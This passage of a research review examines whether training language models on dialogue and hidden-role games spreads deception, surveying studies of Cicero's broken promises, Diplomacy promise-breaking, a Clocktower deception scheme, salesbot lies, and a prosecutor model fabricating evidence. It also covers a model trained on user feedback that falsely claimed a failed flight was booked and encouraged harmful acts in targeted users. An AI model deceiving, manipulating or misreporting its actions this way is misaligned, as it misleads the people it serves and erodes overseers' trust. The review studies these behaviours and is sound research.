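*Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* tests whether training a model on one game always improves its play in similar games. If it did, a developer could guess where a skill would appear next. The study uses 15 tasks, each consisting of one role in one of nine text games. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B to imitate successful play in each task, then tested every copy on all 15.

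Transfer often went only one way. Learning to describe a grid so that a partner could redraw it raised the model's score by 20 points on a second task, describing a grid so that a partner could pick it out from three. Learning the second task lowered the score on the first by 13 points. Games about grids and exploration generally helped with word games more than word games helped each other. Learning to guess words in a version of Wordle raised the model's score at giving Taboo clues by 15 points, while learning to give Taboo clues raised it by only 5.

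The researchers then checked whether the changes in the models' weights could have predicted this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes from learning two roles in the same game overlapped by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.24 for roles in different games. But large overlaps occurred both where training on one task helped with another, as with the first grid task and a game about comparing two grids, and where it hurt, as with the two Taboo roles. Overlap is also the same in both directions, so it cannot predict transfer that goes only one way.

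These figures are rough because each task had only about 20 test games, and they come mostly from cooperative games. In this version of Taboo, the clue-giver wants a partner to guess the word and must avoid certain related words, so she gains nothing by hiding her purpose. The results are therefore not direct evidence of what Adversarial Taboo teaches. They do suggest that developers will have to test for transfer, because neither a game's appearance nor the change in the model's weights reliably predicts it.

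### Imitation or reward

The training method also affects transfer. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on seven games from the same collection, including cooperative Taboo and three versions of Wordle. They held out several others, such as the word-association game Codenames and a map-navigation game. They compared imitation, GRPO with a reward for playing well, and DPO, which uses pairs of successful and unsuccessful attempts to make the successful ones more probable.

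Each game score below is the percentage of games the model completed within the rules, multiplied by the quality of its play in those games. The last column is the average score on two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | New rounds of the training games | Held-out games | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| Imitation, then DPO on whole games | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
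| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 |

Imitation doubled the model's score on the training games but didn't help with new ones, and it lowered the model's score on the general benchmarks by 12 points. With GRPO, the model learned less about the training games but more that it could use elsewhere. Over half of the gain on held-out games came from breaking the rules less often, which is unrelated to influencing a partner.

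Skills learned by imitation sometimes transfer to new games. When Horst and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters, imitation raised its score on held-out games from 47.4 to 54.4. They lacked the resources to try GRPO at that size. But in both this study and He and colleagues' study, small models transferred more to new games when trained with rewards than when trained by imitation. If rewards also spread deceptive habits further, that would be a reason to test models trained through self-play more widely than models that have only copied transcripts.

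### A held-out game about deception

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a base version of Qwen3-4B through self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple trading negotiation. One of the held-out games was Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of two statements is true and tries to get the other to choose the false one. The model's win rate in this game against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%.

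Two comparisons make this weaker evidence that deception transfers than it first appears. A copy trained only on noughts and crosses won 79.9% of its games, and the ordinary instruction-trained version of the model, with none of this game training, won 75.5%. Most of the rise must therefore have come from something more basic, such as learning to follow the instructions of a game.

Training only on the negotiation game produced a win rate of 82.8%, about three points higher than training only on noughts and crosses. When models that had each trained on one game played one another, the one trained on negotiation won 55.8% of its games of Truth and Deception. Practice at negotiating may have helped a little. The win rates are not broken down by role, so the advantage could have come from lying better or from detecting lies better.

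### Selling a faulty product

He and colleagues also tested their model's honesty outside games, using a set of conversations called AI-LieDar. The model played an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a salesperson whose product has a known fault. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the answers. A "partial lie" conceals the problem or dodges the question without stating anything false.

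| Answers in 290 conversations | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps of reward training | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| False statement | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Training a model to imitate the winners of hidden-role games made it more truthful. When a customer asked about a product with a faulty zip, the untrained model said it could "confidently say there are no known issues", while the trained model disclosed the fault. The trained model's replies were also about half as long, which gave it fewer chances to make false claims.

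The reward training then cut false statements by another 16 points, but the model mostly replaced them with partial lies. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. This change in how the model lied resembles the hidden players' shift from checkable lies to accusations that nobody could refute.

The model misled customers about as often after the reward training as before (in 76% of sales conversations, compared with 74%), but less blatantly. This result doesn't fit very well with either the idea that the model learns only a role or the idea that its whole character shifts. The prompt gave the model something to hide, much as a hidden role does, so the test can't show what it would do without that incentive.

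An evasive answer can leave a customer as badly informed as a false one, and it is harder to complain about later. But it might also make her suspicious enough to ask again. He and colleagues measured what the model said but not what the customer came to believe, so we don't know which happened more often. The figures also come from a single training run, and a real customer might have asked different questions.

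### A reward for the next player's reply

Most of the training described so far rewards a message only if it helps the player win. In *Leading the Follower* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues instead rewarded a message for its effect on the next speaker. They published an extended version as *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2026), named after an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

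A large model writes a draft of what a player will say, and a small model, the refiner, rewrites it to be more persuasive. Suppose the speaker is accusing Player 3 of being a werewolf. During training, the large model lists three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player, such as a promise to vote for Player 3, and three that it would not, such as a counter-accusation. A separate, unchanging model then estimates how probable each reply is after a given version u of the message. The reward is

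R(u) = Σ log P(wanted reply | u) − Σ log P(unwanted reply | u),

where each sum covers three replies. If one wording makes every wanted reply twice as probable as another wording does, and the unwanted ones are equally probable under both, its reward is higher by 3 log 2, or about 2.1. The reward doesn't depend on whether the message is true, or even on who wins the game.

The refiner got better at what it was rewarded for during training. A score for the similarity between the next player's actual reply in Werewolf and the wanted replies rose from 0.53 to 0.73. Sixteen volunteers also each played five games of Werewolf with six AI players. They cast an average of 0.39 votes per game against the strongest AI player when it used the refiner and 0.54 when it did not. The sample is small, and the volunteers knew they were playing a game in which others would lie.

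Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the method outside hidden-role games in Sotopia, a simulation in which two characters with private goals hold a conversation. A judge model rates how well each character achieves its goal, from 0 to 10. The refiner raised a simple agent's score from 8.43 to 8.58 and a stronger agent's from 8.70 to 8.92. On a harder set of scenarios, the simple agent gained 0.06 points and the stronger agent gained 0.43.

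The researchers trained a separate refiner for each setting, and the one they used in Sotopia had learned from 3,000 turns of Sotopia conversations. The result shows that the same kind of reward works in another setting, but it leaves open whether a skill learned in Werewolf carries over to ordinary conversation. Putting the Werewolf refiner into Sotopia without further training would have tested this more directly.

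Their examples also show how much the setting affects what a model learns from such a reward. In Sotopia, a student wants to go camping with a biologist who objects to the dirt and discomfort. The refined message meets her objections by proposing a cabin with a bed and a shower, and she agrees. In One Night Werewolf, the refined message helps a werewolf confuse the villagers with a plausible but flawed theory about who swapped roles.

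### Mathematics and general reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues found much larger gains on tasks that don't involve persuasion. After self-play on their three games, the base version of Qwen3-4B averaged 44.5 across eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, up from 34.0. A copy trained to imitate a larger model's games reached only 39.7.

The model reached 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone. Players of Kuhn poker bluff by betting and never talk, so the model achieved most of the improvement without practising persuasion. GPT-4.1 searched the model's reasoning for familiar patterns and found that, late in training, the model worked through problems case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These results fit the idea that the games improved the model's general reasoning, as may also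 have happened with SPAG and DEPT.

The gains were smaller in models that already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a reasoning model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved by 1.4. Self-play may therefore have brought out abilities that ordinary training would also have brought out.

A later study, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It trained smaller models on transcripts of a 32-billion-parameter model playing the same three games, and compared this with training on the same amount of text from ordinary reasoning problems. On a different set of 13 benchmarks, the score of the base version of Qwen3-4B rose from 45.5 to 60.6 with the game transcripts and to 60.8 with the ordinary problems. Adding self-play after training on the transcripts raised the scores of four models by 0.2 to 1.9 points. One of them, Mistral-Nemo,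 showed no overall gain from the games, even with self-play.

Li and colleagues found that a greater variety of games helped. Qwen3-4B scored 62.5 after training on transcripts from 29 families of games, most of which a language model had invented. Transcripts that kept the moves but left out the reasoning lowered its score to 28.8, so the benefit depended on the larger model's written reasoning. This suggests that most of the gain in reasoning doesn't require competition, although the study did not repeat the original experiment, which used self-play from the start.

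Other researchers have tried to make more of the reasoning carry over. *Stratagem* (2026) identifies reasoning too specific to one game as a barrier to transfer and describes a method that reinforces more general reasoning. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model learned from a search program's ranking of possible moves. Its win rate on games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average mathematics score rose from 24.1 to 36.6, but the amount of transfer varied between models.

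### What has and hasn't been tested

Nobody appears to have trained a model on a competitive language game and then measured whether it became better at persuading people outside games. The AI-LieDar test comes closest, but it measured honesty rather than persuasion and used a model in place of a human.

| Study | Training | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Three hidden-role games | Three new hidden-role games | Win rate up from 40% to 54% with reward training, then down to 45% |
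| He and colleagues | The same games | Honesty with a simulated person | False statements down from 47% to 31%, partial lies up from 27% to 45% |
| *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* | One role at a time, mostly in cooperative games | Other roles and games | Gains and losses, often in one direction only |
| Horst and colleagues | Seven dialogue games | Held-out games | Score up from 24.6 to 33.9 with GRPO, down to 22.5 with imitation |
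| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and negotiation | Truth and Deception | Win rate up from 50% to 84%, but 80% after noughts and crosses alone |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | Sotopia conversations | New Sotopia scenarios | Goal score up by 0.06 to 0.43 points out of 10 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and negotiation | Eight reasoning benchmarks | Average up from 34.0 to 44.5 |
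| Li and colleagues | Transcripts of the same three games, then self-play | Thirteen reasoning benchmarks | Average up from 45.5 to 60.6, then to 62.5 |
| *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* | Rankings of moves from a search program | Held-out games and mathematics | Win rate up from 15% to 45%, mathematics from 24.1 to 36.6 |

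## Match play in Diplomacy and hidden-role games

A training experiment compares a model before and after training. Most matches between AI systems, or between AI and people, compare different players, so they can show how well a system deceives but not where it learned to. The best-known case is Cicero, which Meta trained to play Diplomacy. Meta described the training in enough detail to tell which parts of Cicero's behaviour a reward for winning could have shaped.

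### How Cicero planned and wrote

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two main parts, a planner that chose the moves and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that wrote the messages. The language model learned to imitate people by training on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games.

Without further guidance, such a model writes what a typical player would write, whether or not that suits the plan. The researchers therefore labelled each training message with "intents", the moves it implied for the sender and the receiver. During a game, the planner supplied the intents and the model wrote a message to match. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the model might write a message requesting Austria's support there.

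Human players lie, so the moves they made were unreliable labels. The researchers instead used moves predicted by a model, which they trained only on exchanges in which the players seemed truthful about their orders.

To choose Cicero's moves, the planner first predicted what each of the other six players would do. In simplified form, it gave a move a the probability

P(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is how often people make that move in that position after that conversation, Q(a) is what the move is worth to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. After such a promise, people withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but in this position an attack is worth 0.1 more. If λ is 0.1, the weight on the attack grows by a factor of about 2.7, and the predicted chance of an attack rises to 40%. If λ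 is 0.05, it rises to 65%. Cicero could therefore allow for lies without classifying any message as true or false.

The planner learned to estimate the value of positions through reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. These practice games contained no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation, so the training never changed the language model that wrote Cicero's messages. It influenced the messages indirectly. The planner used its estimates to choose the intents, including the moves that Cicero would encourage the other player to make, and a filter removed messages that seemed likely to weaken Cicero's position.

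Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. The researchers did not tell the players which games included an AI system. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. One player mentioned suspecting that it might be a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short, five-minute negotiation rounds helped hide its mistakes.

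### Promises that Cicero broke

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", because its messages reflected the moves it intended to make that turn. Experts checked unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

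In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game transcripts and reached a different conclusion. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had agreed on the attack before making the promise, so a later change of plan can't explain it.

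Cicero also agreed with England to keep an area free of military units, then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. After a fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The design helps to explain how this could happen. The planner supplied Cicero's moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year was probably no more reliable than a human player's. The planner also reconsidered its moves after every message, and a promise carried little weight in the final choice. Cicero picked the move with the highest value of

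u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is what the move is worth to Cicero, τ(a) is again how likely a person would be to make it after the same conversation, and λ is only 0.003. If people who make a certain promise are 90 times as likely to keep it as to break it, keeping it earns a bonus of 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.0135. Cicero would break the promise if the betrayal was worth any more than that.

The filters also left gaps. In a test, one filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. Another, which protected Cicero's position, could remove a message that revealed a coming attack to its target. Keeping quiet about an attack is normal in Diplomacy, but it is still deception if the aim is to leave a neighbour with a false belief. The girlfriend story served no plan. Players in the training games presumably made similar excuses, and the language model imitated them.

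These examples disprove a Cicero developer's claim, quoted by Park and colleagues, that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They are weaker support for calling it "an expert liar", as Park and colleagues do, because selected examples don't show how often Cicero lied or how it compared with the people in the same games. They also don't show that rewarding Cicero for winning taught it to write lies. It learned to write from people who often lied, and the reward shaped its plans, not the language model that put them into words.

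### Talk or tactics

If Cicero won by deceiving people, its wins must have depended on its messages. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the messages mattered by having seven copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote freely in a third of the games. In another third, only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest, the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

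Messages about moves did best, but they were worth only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, which is a middling position, was worth 2.8. The interval includes an effect of nearly one supply centre, so talk may have mattered a little. People may also be easier to sway than copies of Cicero, which discount any promise that the sender would gain by breaking.

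The researchers therefore also ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, who played for more than 200 hours in total. They counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and then didn't order it. They counted persuasion when a player dropped a planned move for one somebody else had suggested. The human players also marked messages they considered lies.

Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could also reliably identify it. It had passed for human in the league, perhaps because nobody had asked the players there to look for an AI.

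The measures are rough, because a player who promises a move and then has to defend himself elsewhere hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, and some deception involves no promise at all. But these problems affect people's messages as well as Cicero's, so they don't obviously explain the difference. Cicero carried out at least one planned deception, but it seems to have won mainly by moving its units better.

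### Language models without Diplomacy training

Later models can play without a purpose-built planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary language models the board as text and a list of legal moves. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, and larger models generally scored higher.

The two best players, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, had different relations with the other powers. o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew. With negotiation, the two models' scores differed by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. When the researchers banned messages, o3 led by 3.1 points. They suggest that friendly relations had lowered o3's score by making it less likely to take territory from its allies.

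The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify the promises that four models made as France in eight games each, and to check them against the orders the models then gave. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
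| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, the rates ran from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most and broke those. But the models may have broken some promises by mistake. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a correct order at the right moment, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid. The measure counts a failure to act as a broken promise, even if the model intended to keep it.

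A model can't break a promise not to attack by submitting a faulty order, so the first two columns are better evidence of betrayal, although a model might still forget what it had promised. Kimi-K2 broke these promises two to three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models broke promises to join an attack at nearly the same rate.

In another test, the researchers put Turkey in a position where every other power considered it an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies worked 11% of the time, and both lies and apologies did much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command ordering the listener to obey worked 31% of the time. The listener was always Mistral-Small. A human player would probably not take such a command seriously, so its success is weak evidence of skill at influencing people.

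Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), a popular account of such matches, reported that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". But playing a match doesn't change a model's weights. A model may adapt to its opponents during a game, but it already has the underlying skill when the game starts. The same must be true of the models that misled their companions in *Four Bridges*.

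### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more elaborate, and every player's role has a special power. An evil player called the Demon kills someone each night, with help from evil minions, and the good players win by executing the Demon. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reported on 386 games in which copies of one model played all the good players and copies of another played all the evil ones.

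GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came out about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elo ratings come from chess. A player with a lead of d points should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of games, so a lead of 430 points means winning about 92%.

In one game, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. Alex, a minion, was the Baron, whose power did not depend on staying alive. Alex called himself expendable in a private message to Harper and suggested that Harper accuse him. Harper did, and the good players executed Alex.

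One of the good players was the Undertaker, who learns the role of anyone the players execute. He announced that Alex had been the Baron, so the good players concluded that Harper's information was real. They now trusted Harper, the Demon, more than anyone else, and Harper kept killing them until the evil team won.

The scheme depended on one false claim, that Harper was the Investigator. The accusation was true, and the good players confirmed it with sound evidence, so anyone who checked only the accusation would have judged the Demon honest.

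The ratings don't isolate this kind of skill, however. Patel attributes the gap to better coherence over long games, coordination between agents and strategic reasoning, all of which also help the good team. Mirakhor (2026) tries to separate deception from other ways of winning in AmongUs-X, a set of more than 8,700 games based on Among Us. The dataset records players' beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, so researchers can see whether a speaker changed anyone's mind.

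The ratings also can't show where the skill came from. Astra and Opus 4.6 come from different companies and differ in much more than any practice at games, so the gap between their ratings shows only what each can do. If a single model gained 430 points after training on hidden-role games, that would be good evidence that the training had taught it to play them.

### Are models better liars than people?

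Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, collected 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o controlled all ten players, and 28 games between people recruited online. They removed the roles from the transcripts and asked another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to name the two mafia members. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. The researchers concluded that models deceive better than people.

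The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The researchers scored a partial transcript of each game up to the end of each day, so the percentages rest on 111 and 87 transcripts that overlap heavily. Even if the transcripts were independent, the gap of 6.4 points would be smaller than its standard error of about 7. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, which makes a lucky guess more likely and accounts for about 2.5 points of the gap. On day four the order reversed, and the detector found a mafia member in 78% of nine model games and 62.5% of eight human ones.

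The transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to lying. Messages averaged 110 words in the model games and 6 in the human games, and the models sent more of them, so the detector received nearly 70 times as much text per game. In the model games, GPT-4o wrote for both the townspeople and the mafia, so the mafia may have blended in because everyone sounded alike. No human judged the games, so we don't know whether a person would have found the models harder to catch.

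### Lying for a better price

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained with one another in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. Language models judged how often each model lied, without knowing which model had written the transcript, and the researchers checked these judgements against human ones. The lie rate was 11.3% for Grok 4, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

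More lying was associated with slightly better deals. A lie rate of 100% rather than 0% was associated with a share of the gain only 3.2 percentage points larger. This is a correlation, so lying may not have caused the difference. Grok 4 performed competitively while lying relatively little.

The terms under negotiation made a bigger difference. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% when a deal had several terms, such as a salary and a start date, and 46.8% when it had only a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments about price alone depend mostly on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival offers. Testing o4-mini-high only on job offers would have made it seem fairly honest.

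GPT-5 also bargained with students who had just taken a negotiation course. It captured 60.3% of the gain when haggling over the price of a property and 46.2% in a job negotiation with several terms, where the students' small lead could have been due to chance. A model can therefore outbargain trained people over a price, but these results don't show whether it did so by lying, arguing well or holding firm.

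### Do game results predict honesty elsewhere?

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, ran 1,152 matches between 12 models in a version of Among Us built inside the video game Minecraft. Comparing the models' win rates as impostors with their scores on a test of honesty outside the game would be one way to test whether the models that win by deception are also less honest elsewhere.

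With only 12 models, such a comparison could tell us very little. A correlation from 12 pairs of scores has to be stronger than about 0.58, in either direction, to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, which is large by the standards of psychology, a study of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.57. The actual uncertainty is greater because the models are not independent. Five of the 12 came from Google, and models from one company are likely to share data and training methods.

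A larger sample might find no relation either, because the two scores measure different things. An impostor's win rate reflects a capability, whereas a test of honesty usually measures how readily a model says something false, which is closer to a propensity. Much of the impostors' deception in this game was also nonverbal, so a test of what models say would not detect it. The three most successful models pretended to do the crew's chores 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful.

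The clearest pattern in the results was that models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates. The correlation between the two win rates was 0.71, although with only 12 models the 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.9. General skill at the game probably explains much of both win rates. Ahn and colleagues call the deception they measured "game-bounded" and leave its transfer to ordinary conversation for later work.

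Deception in one game does not even reliably predict deception in another. In *When Agents Lie*, models played a series of repeated games, announcing what they would do before they acted. The same model could always do what it announced in one game and almost never in another. Zaman and colleagues' rankings also barely agreed from one setting to the next. A model's record at Werewolf is therefore a poor guide to what it will tell a customer, whether or not training on Werewolf would change what it says.

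### Games that models already know

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) raises a further problem with familiar games. Strategy guides for Among Us, Diplomacy and Avalon are widely available online, so a clever bluff may be one the model has read about. A model that recognises a game may also imitate how people play it without behaving that way elsewhere.

They therefore invented a hidden-role game and wrote ten versions of it, with settings such as a fantasy quest, a hospital and a police force. Five players go on a series of missions. Before each mission, each player secretly chooses to cooperate or sabotage it, and afterwards the cooperators can accuse someone. Because players choose their own roles, the game measures a model's willingness to deceive separately from its skill at deceiving.

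In more than 1,000 games with 12 models, the models' skill at deception did not match their willingness to deceive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time, more than any other model, but was the most successful saboteur when it chose that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 20% of the time and was less effective at sabotage. If the researchers had assigned the roles, as Werewolf does, they would have found that Claude was the best deceiver but missed that it was the least inclined to deceive.

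The researchers also tested open models after removing their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose sabotage much more often, but altered models were generally worse at achieving their goals. A change to a model can therefore make it more likely to deceive without making it better at deceiving.

An obviously fictional setting does not explain the deception by at least one model, Gemma3-27B, which cooperated in 85% of fantasy missions and only 12% of police ones. If models deceived only because they recognised a game, they should have sabotaged more in the fantasy version than in the realistic ones. Claude and Qwen2.5 did fit that pattern. Claude chose sabotage in 24% of fantasy missions and almost never in the hospital, while Qwen2.5 cooperated in 12% of fantasy missions and 87% of police ones.

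LieCraft's own criticism partly applies to it. Every version explains the rules and awards points for successful sabotage, so even a version set in a hospital is recognizable as a game. Olson and colleagues removed the familiar strategies, but the rules and scoring probably still signal that deception is allowed.

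## Evidence from training on influence outside games

The best evidence that training can make a model more persuasive to people comes from research on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models, which tried to win them over on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

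The researchers tried two ways of making two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, more persuasive. In the first, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second used a separate reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

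Imitation produced no significant gain. Picking replies moved opinion by a further 2.3 percentage points on average. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Picking replies also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, while imitation raised it by 4.9.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and method moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. With these combinations, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

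The inaccuracy was probably a by-product. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, but inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive.

Using a reward model to pick replies doesn't change the persuader's weights, so this method can't show whether a skill carries over to other tasks. A comparison between two versions of GPT-4o is more suggestive. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two apparently differed only in the later stages of their training, which OpenAI has not described in detail. If OpenAI was not trying to make the model more persuasive, the increase in persuasiveness was a side effect, yet it was larger than the gain from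 a method designed for persuasion.

Imitation did better in a smaller experiment that changed a model's weights. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, and then on persuasive arguments. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Adding the argument training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy training alone. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, the average reader of the fully trained model moved further than about 62% of the other model's readers. This experiment is hard to compare with Hackenburg and colleagues' study, because GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text here, while a single message from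 GPT-4o moved opinion by about seven points there.

### The prosecutor's inventions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closest to game training, because they used reinforcement learning on a task with roles, turns and a score. A model prosecutes a real case from London's Old Bailey, where the trials took place between 1674 and 1913, and another model plays a juror. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward is

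r = μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of conviction and μ₃ is the probability after the third turn. The prosecutor is supposed to use only the evidence on the list, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others. Against a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1, the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, one claim the researchers classed as fabricated was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

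The trained models then tried two new tasks, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice. They fabricated substantially more in both than before training. For Qwen3-8B, the number of fabrications more than doubled. Of the results from outside games, this transfer to new subjects and roles bears most directly on the question of game training. But both tasks still involved persuasion, so the results don't show what the models would do when a user simply asked for information.

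Some of the fabrications were errors rather than deception. When the researchers asked the models whether particular fabricated claims were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier ones, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. The models had become worse at distinguishing evidence from fabrication. A false claim about a house misinforms the buyer either way, but it is deception only if the model recognises the claim as false.

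The hidden-role training by He and colleagues had the opposite effect on outright falsehoods, which fell while evasions rose. The difference may be due to the opponents, because Werewolf players can check some claims against the record of the game, whereas the juror evidently let most made-up claims pass.

In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training with a reward that favoured a company's interests did not significantly increase how often models deceived. The experiment covered only a few open models and a modest number of conversations, so it could have missed a small increase.

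### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot company might reward replies that users like, without intending to persuade anyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using simulated users who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. Over several rounds, training made the liked replies more probable and the disliked ones less probable.

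In one setting, the model tried to book a flight and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. In another setting, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence approved of replies that encouraged them, and the model learned to encourage them.

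The researchers then changed this second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the background implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the background implied neither. The more skilful seller in the earlier example similarly bluffed only the buyers who would believe it.

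The harmful habits carried over to related situations, and often from one of the four settings to another. But standard tests of flattery and toxicity barely detected them, and in the 2% case the model scored no differently from the original. A developer who ran only these tests after training a model on games could miss the same kind of change.

The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment shows what this reward can teach a model but not how often real users would teach it. Unlike in a game, the user being influenced gave the score and had not agreed to any deception.

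### Competing for an audience

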